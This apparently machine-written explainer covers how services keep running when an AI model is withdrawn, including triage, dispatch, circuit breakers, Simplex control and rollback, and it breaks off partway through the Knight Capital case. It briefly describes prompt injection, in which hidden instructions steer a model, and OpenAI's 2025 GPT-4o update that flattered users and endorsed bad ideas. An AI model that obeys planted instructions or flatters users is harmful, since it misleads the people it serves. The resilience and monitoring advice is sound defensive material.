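# Fallback modes for AI models in services people depend on

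## What a fallback mode is and when one is needed

A fallback mode is a way of keeping a service running after its operator has taken an AI model out of use. Hospitals, emergency call centers, customer-support departments and electricity grid operators now use such models, and an outage, a fault, an attack or a legal order can make one unavailable at short notice. Something else must then do the model's work, or the service stops. Much of what is known about this situation comes from people who faced similar ones before AI was in use: hospital staff whose computers failed, pilots whose automation cut out, engineers who run large software systems, and controllers who balance power grids.

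### An evening without the triage model

Suppose that at 6 p.m. an emergency department switches off its triage model, which helps nurses sort arriving patients by urgency. A nurse gives each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which determines who goes straight in and who waits. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model of this kind at three emergency departments in one US health system. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and manner of arrival to estimate the probability of three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. The model recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of either of the first two is high enough. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within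 seconds, and may overrule it.

Once the model is off, the staff need different things at different times.

- In the next minute, the nurse needs to know that the recommendations have stopped and that any still on the screen may be unreliable. She also needs another way to choose a level for the patient in front of her, and she has little time to do it: *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* puts a triage assessment at three to five minutes.
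- In the next hour, the nurse in charge needs to know why the model is off and roughly for how long. If it was giving bad advice, someone has to look again at the patients it helped to sort that afternoon, some of whom are still in the waiting room. The triage desk may need a second nurse.
- By the next day, the hospital needs a staffing plan for working without the model, a record of which patients went through triage by which method, and a named person who decides when the model comes back.

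The staffing plan matters more than it may seem. After the three departments introduced the model, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and many of those patients could go through a fast track. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the model. The departments took in 9.6% more visits with no extra staff or space, or about 14 more patients a day in each. The size of the effect is open to doubt, because this was a before-and-after comparison and its lead author works for the diagnostics company Danaher. The study also didn't measure what happens when a hospital withdraws the model. But if even half the gain is real, a hospital that does so loses capacity it has already filled, and queues may grow late in the evening, well after the nurses have got used to working without the model's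 recommendations.

### What the models do, and how long each service can wait

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest or worst disruption the firm will accept. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) applies this idea to AI in finance. The idea suits hospitals and power grids equally well, though the tolerances differ greatly between services.

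In medical triage the next patient may be minutes away, so another method has to be ready at once if the model fails. It is unclear how many departments are in this position, because surveys tend to count hospital AI in general rather than triage specifically. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a 2026 poll of executives at 120 US health systems, in which 75% had at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Chang and colleagues also found that 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got some of it from the company that supplies their health records, so a failure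 of the records system could also disable the model.

Emergency dispatch centers mostly limit AI to peripheral tasks. In New Orleans, an automated attendant answers a 911 call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). It asks whether the caller is phoning about that crash, and any answer other than yes returns the caller to the queue for a human. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords in live calls and alerts a supervisor, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025).

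AI handles more of the load at other centers. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that AI tools cut non-emergency calls by up to 40% at one center and by 36% on average at another. If a tool that takes 40 of every 100 such calls fails, staff who were answering 60 must answer all 100, two-thirds more than they are used to. They may barely notice on a quiet night, but during a storm the queue can build within minutes. Where the same staff also answer emergency calls, someone reporting a heart attack waits in that queue too.

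Customer support can usually wait longest. Most questions about a bill will keep for hours or a day, although a customer locked out of a bank account may need help sooner. AI assistants here answer routine questions and pass on the rest. When Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May, spending on AI had risen 38% while overall service budgets had grown 2%. Meanwhile, the number of people who could take over from the AI is shrinking. In Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), more than 80% of organizations expected to cut support staff within 18 months. A separate survey by Gartner (2026) found only 31% making or planning layoffs because of AI. Both results can be true if much of the reduction comes from hiring freezes and from not replacing people who leave, which draw less attention than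 layoffs but still leave fewer people to answer the phones. Of the 3,566 customers Gartner (2026) surveyed, 87% called the option of reaching a human essential.

Grid operators have to match the supply of electricity to demand at every moment, so they forecast both and schedule power plants ahead of time. ERCOT manages 90% of the Texas load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that predict the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible users. The forecasts look two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps, and are updated every hour. This schedule roughly indicates how long operators could manage without the tools. If the tools stop, operators still have the last forecast, but its five-minute detail runs out after two hours and the hourly figures become outdated as the weather changes.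 ERCOT describes its own adoption of AI as slow, partly because engineers find the models hard to interpret. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that other utilities also use AI to forecast demand, but that outputs nobody can audit limit wider use.

### Fallback, failover, rollback and degraded mode

People who run computer systems often mix up the terms for what happens after a failure. Suppose a company rents a support assistant from an AI provider. If one of the provider's data centers fails, the same model, already running in another, can pick up the traffic. This is failover, which moves the work to an equivalent component. If last week's update made the answers worse, the company can return to the previous version, which is called rollback. If neither is possible, staff can answer customers from a script. This is a fallback, a different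 way of doing the model's work. During the fallback, the company might handle only billing and lost passwords, and promise a reply within a day. The service is then in degraded mode, with less speed, accuracy or scope than usual but within stated limits.

Software engineers also use "fallback" in a narrower sense. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, describes a cascade for individual requests. A case that the main model cannot handle reliably goes to a simpler model, then to fixed rules, and finally to a person, or else the system declines to answer. A company with such a cascade is only partly prepared for withdrawal, because withdrawal removes the main model for every request at once. Rules and reviewers that used to handle a small number of odd cases must then handle all the ordinary ones as well.

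Two further terms describe what a service can tolerate. A system is fail-safe if stopping leaves things safe. An assistant that approves refunds is fail-safe because when it stops, no wrong refund goes out and the customer merely waits. A fail-operational system has to keep working after something in it breaks, because stopping is itself dangerous. A power grid has to be fail-operational, since nobody can pause the demand for electricity while engineers repair a forecast. The triage model is fail-safe, since a blank space on the nurse's screen hurts nobody by itself, but the triage desk has to keep sorting patients, so the desk needs the fallback.

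Shelby points out that a firm can have an accurate, fair and well-documented model but no rehearsed way of running the service without it. Tests of the model alone will miss this gap. He says most AI rules address whether a system deserves reliance, while a separate body of rules addresses whether the service survives when the system fails. Different departments tend to handle these two questions.

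### Four reasons to withdraw a model

The model may be unreachable. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. In such a case nobody has to decide whether to stop using the model, because it is already unavailable and everyone can see that. An earlier version from the same provider is probably unreachable too.

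A service may also need a fallback because the operator finds that the model is wrong or harmful. The model is still running in this case, so a person has to judge whether the service is better off without it. Rolling back to an earlier version can help if an update introduced the fault, but not if the world has changed and the earlier version is just as out of date.

A compromised model is one that an attacker controls or can steer. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or document and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Shelby notes that when a model can also act, for instance by moving money, the attack endangers the whole service. The operator must above all respond quickly, but also has to check what else the attacker reached, because a replacement that uses the same passwords or reads the same poisoned documents is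 no safer.

Finally, an authority may order the model shut off, as Italy's data protection regulator did with ChatGPT in 2023 and the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. This can happen even when the model is working perfectly. The order's wording and the amount of warning it gives both matter. An order may cover every version of the model, which would rule out rollback.

The amount of warning also varies within the other three. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health apps, distinguishes whether the developer planned a change from whether users heard about it beforehand. A shutdown that the provider planned for months can still be sudden for users, and a hospital or call center that rents its model can lose it just as suddenly.

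### Silent degradation

Error is the hardest of the four reasons to notice. An unreachable model produces an error message and an order arrives in writing, but a model that is getting worse may keep answering on time and in the right format, a problem called silent degradation. Engineers call a related problem grey failure, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case.

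His example is a model that scores loan applications. The lender starts serving customers who differ from the people in the training data. Every application still gets a score within the time limit and the dashboards show no problems, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. An impact tolerance that counts only minutes of downtime would not be breached.

An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss their wishes with them. Its predictions became 7 percentage points worse during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to a 2022 study described in Scientific American. A routine check revealed the decline. By then the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, the study's lead author said.

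It is unclear how common such decay is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a test of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time, but it warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will decay. It is clearer that many operators would be slow to notice. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 79% of responding US hospitals with predictive AI monitored or re-evaluated models after installing them, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models.

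Services also differ in how quickly a model's errors can be discovered. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be checked tomorrow. A prediction that a patient will die within months takes months to check, and a dispatcher may never learn that a call was wrongly marked as minor. Shelby proposes deciding in advance how wrong a model may become before the operator treats it as failed, and measuring that directly. Without such a threshold, the decision at 6 p.m. depends on whether someone has a bad feeling about the recommendations and enough authority to act on it.

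### What can take the model's place

When a service can't use its AI model, it has four fallback options. It can switch to another model, either an earlier version or a competitor's, which keeps most of the speed but may share the fault or the supplier that caused the problem. It can use a rule-based system, such as a scoring chart or a phone menu, which behaves predictably but handles only the situations its authors foresaw. People can do the work if enough of them are on shift and still know how. Or the service can turn away some requests or close altogether until the model is available again.

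Very little research directly measures how well any of these performs after an AI is withdrawn. Oh and colleagues observe that most studies look at language models while they are available. In their own study, ten people in South Korea, most of them students, worked for four days without one. Italy's order created a larger natural experiment, and *Beyond Code* (2025) summarizes a study of programmers there who lost ChatGPT. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, and less experienced programmers improved. That is mildly encouraging, but the study covered a short period, and programmers, unlike triage nurses, can postpone hard tasks.

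Even the size of the loss is uncertain. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, concludes that the effect of these systems in working departments is poorly characterized, with small samples and inconsistent measures. A hospital that does not know how much its triage model helps cannot say how much its fallback has to make up for.

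## Switching the model off and back on

Before any of these fallbacks can start, someone has to notice that the model should stop. The people running the service then have to decide to switch it off, transfer the cases it was working on, tell the people affected, run without the model for a period, and eventually bring it back. Researchers have measured the early steps more than the later ones, and most of what has been written about the later steps is advice.

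### Signs of trouble

An unreachable model is easy to detect. The service sends a request, waits a few seconds, and counts a failure if nothing usable comes back. A program can track the share of timeouts and errors minute by minute, and writing it takes no knowledge of medicine or electricity. But that share doesn't show whether the answers are right.

An operator can check the model's answers by testing it every hour on a fixed set of cases whose correct answers are settled. If a triage model has always rated a certain chest-pain case level 2 and now rates it level 4, something has changed, perhaps the software or the units of a blood test. Because the cases are fixed, this check can miss changes in the patients. A model can keep passing a test set from 2019 long after current patients have stopped resembling the ones in it.

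The operator can get around this by comparing recent patients with earlier ones, without waiting to learn what happened to them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They also built a monitor that doesn't require data on who died. It tests whether the model's outputs for a recent batch of patients plausibly come from the same distribution as its outputs for earlier ones.

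The monitor detected changes in how often doctors at one hospital ordered two blood tests. These changes mattered because, for patients with respiratory disease, the chance that the model ranked someone who died above someone who survived fell by about 12 percentage points. The monitor found no significant shift across the pandemic months as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. This was a simulation on old records, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital would face. A two-week window is also useless for detecting an outage, though it is reasonable for tracking a changing population.

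Staff also notice problems, and counting how often they overrule the model is a way to measure their doubts. If nurses usually overrule one recommendation in ten and today overrule one in four, somebody should find out why. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists overrides among the things to monitor after launch, along with near misses and the burden of alerts. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the model may be good or the nurses may have stopped checking it.

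### The sepsis model of 2020

In April 2020, after complaints from nurses, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI deactivated a model that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This is one of the few documented withdrawals of a hospital model. The model, supplied by the health records company Epic Systems, was producing false alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Testing the model on pre-pandemic cases with known answers would probably not have revealed the problem, because the patients had changed rather than the model.

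*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

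It is less clear that the model had become worse. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. But the nurses were getting more alerts than they could use, which was reason enough to pause the alerts whether or not the model had become worse.

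The weekly figures give a rough idea of what a preset threshold would have done. The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9 or 10% up to the week of the first Covid case, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in the following weeks. An alarm set at 14%, about one and a half times the usual share, would have gone off in the third week, when the share reached 15%. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient, so the alarm might have come about a week before the pause. The figures are averages over 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own alarm could have gone off earlier or later. Neither account reports what the nurses relied on once the alerts stopped, or how patients with sepsis fared.

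### Thresholds and the circuit breaker

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting a warning threshold and a stop threshold in advance, with responses ranging from an investigation to temporary suspension when safety is at risk. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* asks for written grounds for suspending a system that guides treatment: performance below a set level, a confirmed case of harm, or a request from the ethics board. People can apply criteria like these over hours or days, but when a model stops answering, a program has to act within seconds.

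Software engineers switch a model off and back on with a program called a circuit breaker. The name comes from the household device, so "closed" means that requests flow to the model and "open" means that they don't. The program is always in one of three states.

1. Closed: requests go to the model. The program counts failures in a row and resets the count after any success. When the count reaches a set number, the breaker opens.
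2. Open: every request goes straight to the fallback, and nobody waits for a model that probably won't answer. After a set time the breaker becomes half-open.
3. Half-open: a few trial requests go to the model and the rest to the fallback. If enough trials succeed in a row, the breaker closes. If one fails, it opens again and the wait starts over.

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to switch between a model and its fallbacks at a solar telescope in eastern China, where a large language model reached over the network plans the observations. A monitor repeatedly checks that the model is reachable. After three failed checks in a row, each with a five-second limit, the system drops to a lower level within a minute. The design's fallbacks are, in order, a smaller on-site model (not yet benchmarked), the telescope's older rule-based scheduler and a human observer.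 One successful call to the main model restores the full system, and a log records every change.

Requiring three failures in a row keeps chance errors from triggering the switch. If a healthy model fails 2% of checks, and the failures are independent, the chance that three checks in a row all fail is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. At one check a minute, that is about four false alarms a year. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because one bad network connection spoils every check while it lasts. Three in a row will happen more often than this calculation suggests, but in those cases the model often really is unreachable.

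Switching the model back on after a single successful check is riskier. Suppose a half-recovered model answers half of its checks on average. It would come back on after about two checks, then run for an average of 14 before three in a row fail and it drops out again. At one check a minute, the service would switch the model off and on about 90 times a day. The telescope may not suffer much from this because it changes levels without a restart, but a triage desk could not work that way.

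A stricter return rule prevents it. If each check succeeds with probability q, the average number of checks before n succeed in a row is (1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)qⁿ). The rule makes little difference to a healthy model and a very large one to a half-recovered model:

| Successes in a row needed to return | Average wait if 98% of checks succeed | Average wait if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 check | 2 checks |
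| 3 | 3 checks | 14 checks |
| 5 | 5 checks | 62 checks |
| 10 | 11 checks | 2,046 checks |

If a model must pass ten checks in a row before it is switched back on, and checks run once a minute, a healthy model returns in about 11 minutes. A model that passes only half its checks stays off for 34 hours on average, and someone should have looked at it by then.

These checks show only whether the model is reachable. The telescope has separate protection against bad answers. Older software tests each command against physical limits before anything moves, and mechanical stops serve as a backup.

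### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers use the Simplex architecture to run a complex component that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller operates the system as long as a simple, trusted one could still bring it back to safety. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove a fast one correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add or remove any, and then run a quick check that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct and at worst takes longer.

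A steering command can't be checked in the same way, because there is no quick test of whether it was right. But a monitor can check whether the command would keep the aircraft or vehicle in a state from which the simple controller can recover, and allow it if so. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years, and the aircraft was supposed to stay within the limits those older laws could handle.

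Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the Simplex architecture to neural networks controlling a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. The network and the safe controller ran on one chip but were isolated, so a fault in one, or an attack on it, could not spread to the other. For the pendulum, they calculated the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller could restore balance. The rover was too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both cases the fallback kept the network's errors from causing a failure.

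The safe controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two need not offer the same functions, and for a rover a controlled stop may be enough. The size of the region from which engineers can certify recovery limits the design. If that region is small, the monitor has to take over early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by choosing among several safe controllers.

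Switching also takes time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car that uses a remote server to plan its path. The server responds more slowly than the car's own computer, so the car needs more distance from other vehicles. The car's software sorts each situation into one of three states. If there is enough distance for the server's slower response, the situation is safe and the server may keep planning. If there is only enough distance to switch over and respond locally, the situation is "guarded", and the server keeps planning while the car prepares its own planner. The local planner can run at a reduced rate during this preparation so that it can take over faster. If there isn't enough distance even to switch over and respond locally, the car switches at once and brakes or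 steers away.

A triage or support model seldom meets these conditions. No formula gives the last moment at which a nurse can still rescue a patient whom the model ranked too low, and the patient may look stable until then. A triage level cannot be checked quickly the way a sorted list can. No one has proved that a tired nurse with a paper chart will assign the right level either. Parts of a support service come closer to meeting the conditions, since a simple program can reject any refund larger than the original payment.

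The lesson about timing does carry over. If a second triage nurse needs 40 minutes to arrive, a department that calls her only once the queue is unsafe has called 40 minutes too late. It can use the warning threshold like the car's guarded state, and call her while the model is still running.

### Whether models follow the fallback rule

A service that switches off one model may still depend on another to redirect the work. Suppose a company uses a small model to route each support message to one of several specialized assistants. If the company withdraws the billing assistant, the small model must start sending billing questions to the general queue, where people answer them.

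*Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that choose from a fixed list of options can do this. Its Paired Fallback Robustness test gives a model each message four times, always with fifteen regular options and one fallback named "Other". In two of the requests, the message's category has its own option, which the model should pick. In the other two, that option is missing and the model should pick the fallback. Within each pair, one request lists the categories that belong to the fallback, and the other uses an equivalent definition, everything outside the regular categories. A model passes on a message only if it gets all four requests right.

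Xie and colleagues ran the test on four models with 4 billion parameters each, using 450 requests to virtual assistants, 385 banking questions and 500 factual questions. Pass rates ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. Misunderstanding the message explains only some of the failures. One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 of the factual questions in a separate task. On those questions, with the "everything outside" wording, it was right 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option and 23.1% of the time when the fallback covered it. Even when given the correct category, another model, JevK5, chose the fallback in only 71.1% of the cases where it should have with one wording, and 14.8% with the other.

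The failure is not universal. A model called Kev, given only the category of each banking question, handled at least 98% of the questions correctly both with and without the regular option. The models tested were small, from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better. Within that range, the larger models chose the fallback more reliably but were not consistently less sensitive to the wording.

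A company can avoid much of the problem by asking the model only for the category and using ordinary code to look up where that category goes. For Intern-Decision on the factual questions, this raised the share handled correctly in both situations from 21.0% to 65.8%. The remaining errors were misclassifications. During a withdrawal, an engineer can change one line in a table instead of relying on a model to follow a new instruction.

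### Who may order the switch

At Michigan a committee made the decision, which can work when a problem builds up over weeks but not when the model fails at 6 p.m. and the committee has gone home. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* therefore recommends both an oversight body and a named clinician who owns the service, and holds the hospital responsible even when a vendor supplies the tool. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients* has the hospital suspend access, preserve the evidence and notify people in an incident, while the developer repairs the model or rolls it back. It also lets clinicians reject any single output.

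For the evening shift, one sensible arrangement is to let the nurse in charge switch the model off on her own judgment, but require the named owner's approval to switch it back on. A needless stop slows triage for some hours, whereas a late one may do a patient much greater harm. At a dispatch center where AI tools take 40% of non-emergency calls, however, a needless stop can itself create a dangerous queue. The decision to switch off there is probably better made by a shift supervisor who can see the staffing levels than by any individual call-taker.

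Hospitals increasingly decide how to switch a model off before they launch it, apart from any legal duty to be able to stop a system. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now have the off switch designed before a tool goes live. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026. According to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), the certification covers areas including governance and monitoring, but it assesses the organization, not its individual AI products. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone at a hospital knows how to switch off a particular model.

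Attention also fades after launch. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a July meeting of about 50 health executives, faculty and sponsors where a recurring theme was that hospitals review AI tools thoroughly at the start but much less so 18 months later. This is only an impression from one meeting, but it fits the survey by Chang and colleagues, in which many hospitals monitored only some of their models. Staff changes make this worse, because a model's named owner may have left by the time someone needs to call her.

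### Cases in progress and notice to users

When a service switches its model off, some cases will be half finished. A support assistant may have promised a refund but not yet issued it. If the person who takes over sees only the customer's last message, the customer may get two refunds or none. The service needs to keep a record, outside the model, of what the model has done and what it was about to do. If an attacker may have been steering the model, staff should hold its pending actions until someone has checked them.

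*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's own interpretation when the output materially affects care. With this record, the nurse in charge can quickly list the patients whom a faulty triage model helped sort. She should start with those still waiting at the less urgent levels, because an error there delays care for a very sick person, whereas patients ranked too high are already getting attention.

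Staff and users then need to know what has happened. The official guidance that TechInformed summarizes recommends separate messages for technical staff, executives and the public. Each should begin with which systems are affected, how this affects users, how far the problem extends and the cause, if known. The guidance warns against vague or promotional language. Customers should be told what to do, or that they don't need to do anything. A bank might write: "Our automated assistant is off. Staff are answering questions about payments and lost passwords, and will reply by noon tomorrow. If someone has stolen your card, call this number now."

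The message that the model is off must not depend on the system that failed. The guidance suggests separate channels such as text messages, phone trees and radios, and cites the Cloudflare outage of November 2025. The clearest notice on a nurse's screen is an empty space marked "off" where the recommendation used to be.

### Bringing the model back

While the fallback is running, the operator can prepare for the model's return with a shadow run, if the model is reachable and no attacker is involved. The model makes recommendations that nobody sees at the time, and staff can later compare them with what the nurses decided and what happened to the patients. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of silent running when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and bringing a model back to a changed population is much like that.

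The conditions for switching the model back on depend on why it went off. After a short outage, a strict circuit-breaker rule may be enough. If the model was giving wrong answers, someone has to find the cause first. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises against retraining as an automatic response and recommends fresh validation, where warranted, before a changed model goes live again. It also recommends that each update have a responsible person's approval and a plan for undoing it. The known-answer cases should now include some from the incident, since a repaired model that passes the earlier cases may still have the fault.

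How long the shadow run should last depends on the rate of serious errors the department will accept. If reviewers find no serious error in n cases, and the cases are typical and independent, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. With 300 clean cases, the rate is probably under 1%. The emergency departments in the study by Levin and colleagues each saw roughly 160 patients a day, so 300 cases would take about two days. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a thousand would take 3,000 cases and nearly three weeks, and many departments would not want to wait that long. They can switch the model back on sooner if a nurse reviews every recommendation at first.

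*Avoiding Missteps* (American Hospital Association, 2026) describes a similar way to expand a model's role. WellSpan, a health system, uses an assistant named ANNA for more than 140,000 patient calls a month. A person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives ANNA more autonomy. A returning model could likewise start with a tenth of the cases, all of them reviewed, and take on more as long as its errors stay below the warning threshold. The extra staff should stay on after the first day, because the fallback takes over again if errors cross the stop threshold.

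The backlog needs a plan as well as enough staff to clear it. If a company sends 3,000 waiting messages to a model that has just recovered, the load may make it fail again. Some messages will also be out of date because the customer has since phoned. Staff can remove these, answer the urgent ones themselves and release the rest at a steady rate. In a hospital, someone may also have to enter paper notes from the outage into the records before the model reads them. Otherwise, the model could miss treatment that a patient received during the outage.

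## Reverting to a previous model or another provider's model

The quickest replacement for a model is usually an earlier version or another provider's model. But the replacement has to be available when the original is not, and it has to work with prompts, tools and thresholds that people usually tuned for the original.

### What to keep for a rollback

An operator that runs its own model needs to keep the old weights (the numbers that training produced) and software that can still load them. An operator that rents a model can't keep the weights, so it depends on the provider's promise of access. In *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page for developers, Anthropic promises not to retire that model before June 9, 2027, a year after its release. This helps with planning but doesn't protect against an outage or a legal order.

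Restoring a model's old weights is rarely enough to restore the old service. A support assistant also depends on a prompt (the standing instructions it receives with each message), connections to tools such as the refund system, and a data format it shares with those tools. Engineers adjust all of these after an update, and the changes are often small and later forgotten. Suppose they update the model in March and change the refund field from dollars to cents in April. If they restore the old model in May but not the old field format, the model will write "40" for a forty-dollar refund, and the customer will get forty cents.

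The operator can avoid this by saving the whole set under one date and restoring it together. The set should include the thresholds and the old version's last test results, because otherwise nobody knows what performance to expect after the rollback. A rollback cannot undo some changes, such as refunds already paid and records written in the new format. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms* therefore calls for government agencies to have a rollback strategy that limits data corruption. It recommends an automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency has defined beforehand, and leaves other failures to human judgment.

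### Why settings tuned to one model fail on another

Small differences in the form of an answer can stop a service. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of the programs GPT-4 wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A person copying the code would hardly have noticed, but software that ran it automatically would have failed nine times in ten.

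A threshold set for one model may be wrong for its replacement, and the error can be hard to notice. Suppose a triage desk recommends level 2 whenever its model puts the chance of intensive care or death at 10% or more. A replacement model ranks patients in the same order but gives each one half the probability. A patient whom the old model put at 16% now gets 8% and drops to level 3. Common accuracy measures that depend only on ranking would show no difference between the models. The desk should use a threshold of 5% with the replacement, but staff can only learn this by running both models on the same past patients.

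Prompts have the same problem, though it is harder to measure. Engineers often add an instruction to correct a fault in one model, and that instruction may affect another model differently. For example, "Never promise a refund" may restrain a model that promises refunds too readily but cause a more cautious one to refuse to discuss refunds at all.

### Negative flips

Even with the right settings, two models with the same accuracy can fail on different cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021), a paper on updating image classifiers, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the outgoing model got right and the incoming one gets wrong. In a rollback, the incoming model is the older one, so the negative flips are the cases that only the newer model got right.

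Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 60 of those cases are the same. After the switch, the service gets 40 cases wrong that it used to get right, and 40 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, but 80 people receive a different answer. In general, the negative flip rate is the incoming model's error rate minus the share of cases that both models get wrong. To calculate it, an operator has to run both models on the same cases and compare the answers one by one, because the two accuracy figures don't show how many errors the models share.

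The flips matter most where people have learned when to trust the model. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, had people make decisions with an AI's advice in a simulated task. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse, because the AI now erred where people had come to rely on it. A triage nurse who knows that the model underrates abdominal pain in elderly patients will correct for it, but she doesn't know what errors the replacement tends to make.

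Developers can reduce the problem. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues trained an add-on that helped an updated language model keep its predecessor's correct answers, and it cut negative flips by up to 40% between two generations of Meta's Llama models. That result comes from benchmarks. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents a model can only measure the flips and warn its nurses about the worst ones.

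### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

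OpenAI's tests before release did not measure flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced the harm quickly, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

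The faulty version was therefore in use for about four days, even though OpenAI owned the old version, employed the engineers who had built it and needed nobody's permission to restore it. OpenAI took about half of that time to recognize the problem. A hospital that depends on a vendor for each of these steps will probably take longer. Changing the prompt, as OpenAI did on Sunday night, is worth copying as a stopgap when it can reduce the fault, because it takes far less time than replacing a model.

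### Rollbacks that made things worse

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. No AI was involved, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes in detail a rollback that went wrong. Knight's new code for its order router reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When customers' orders arrived carrying the flag, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

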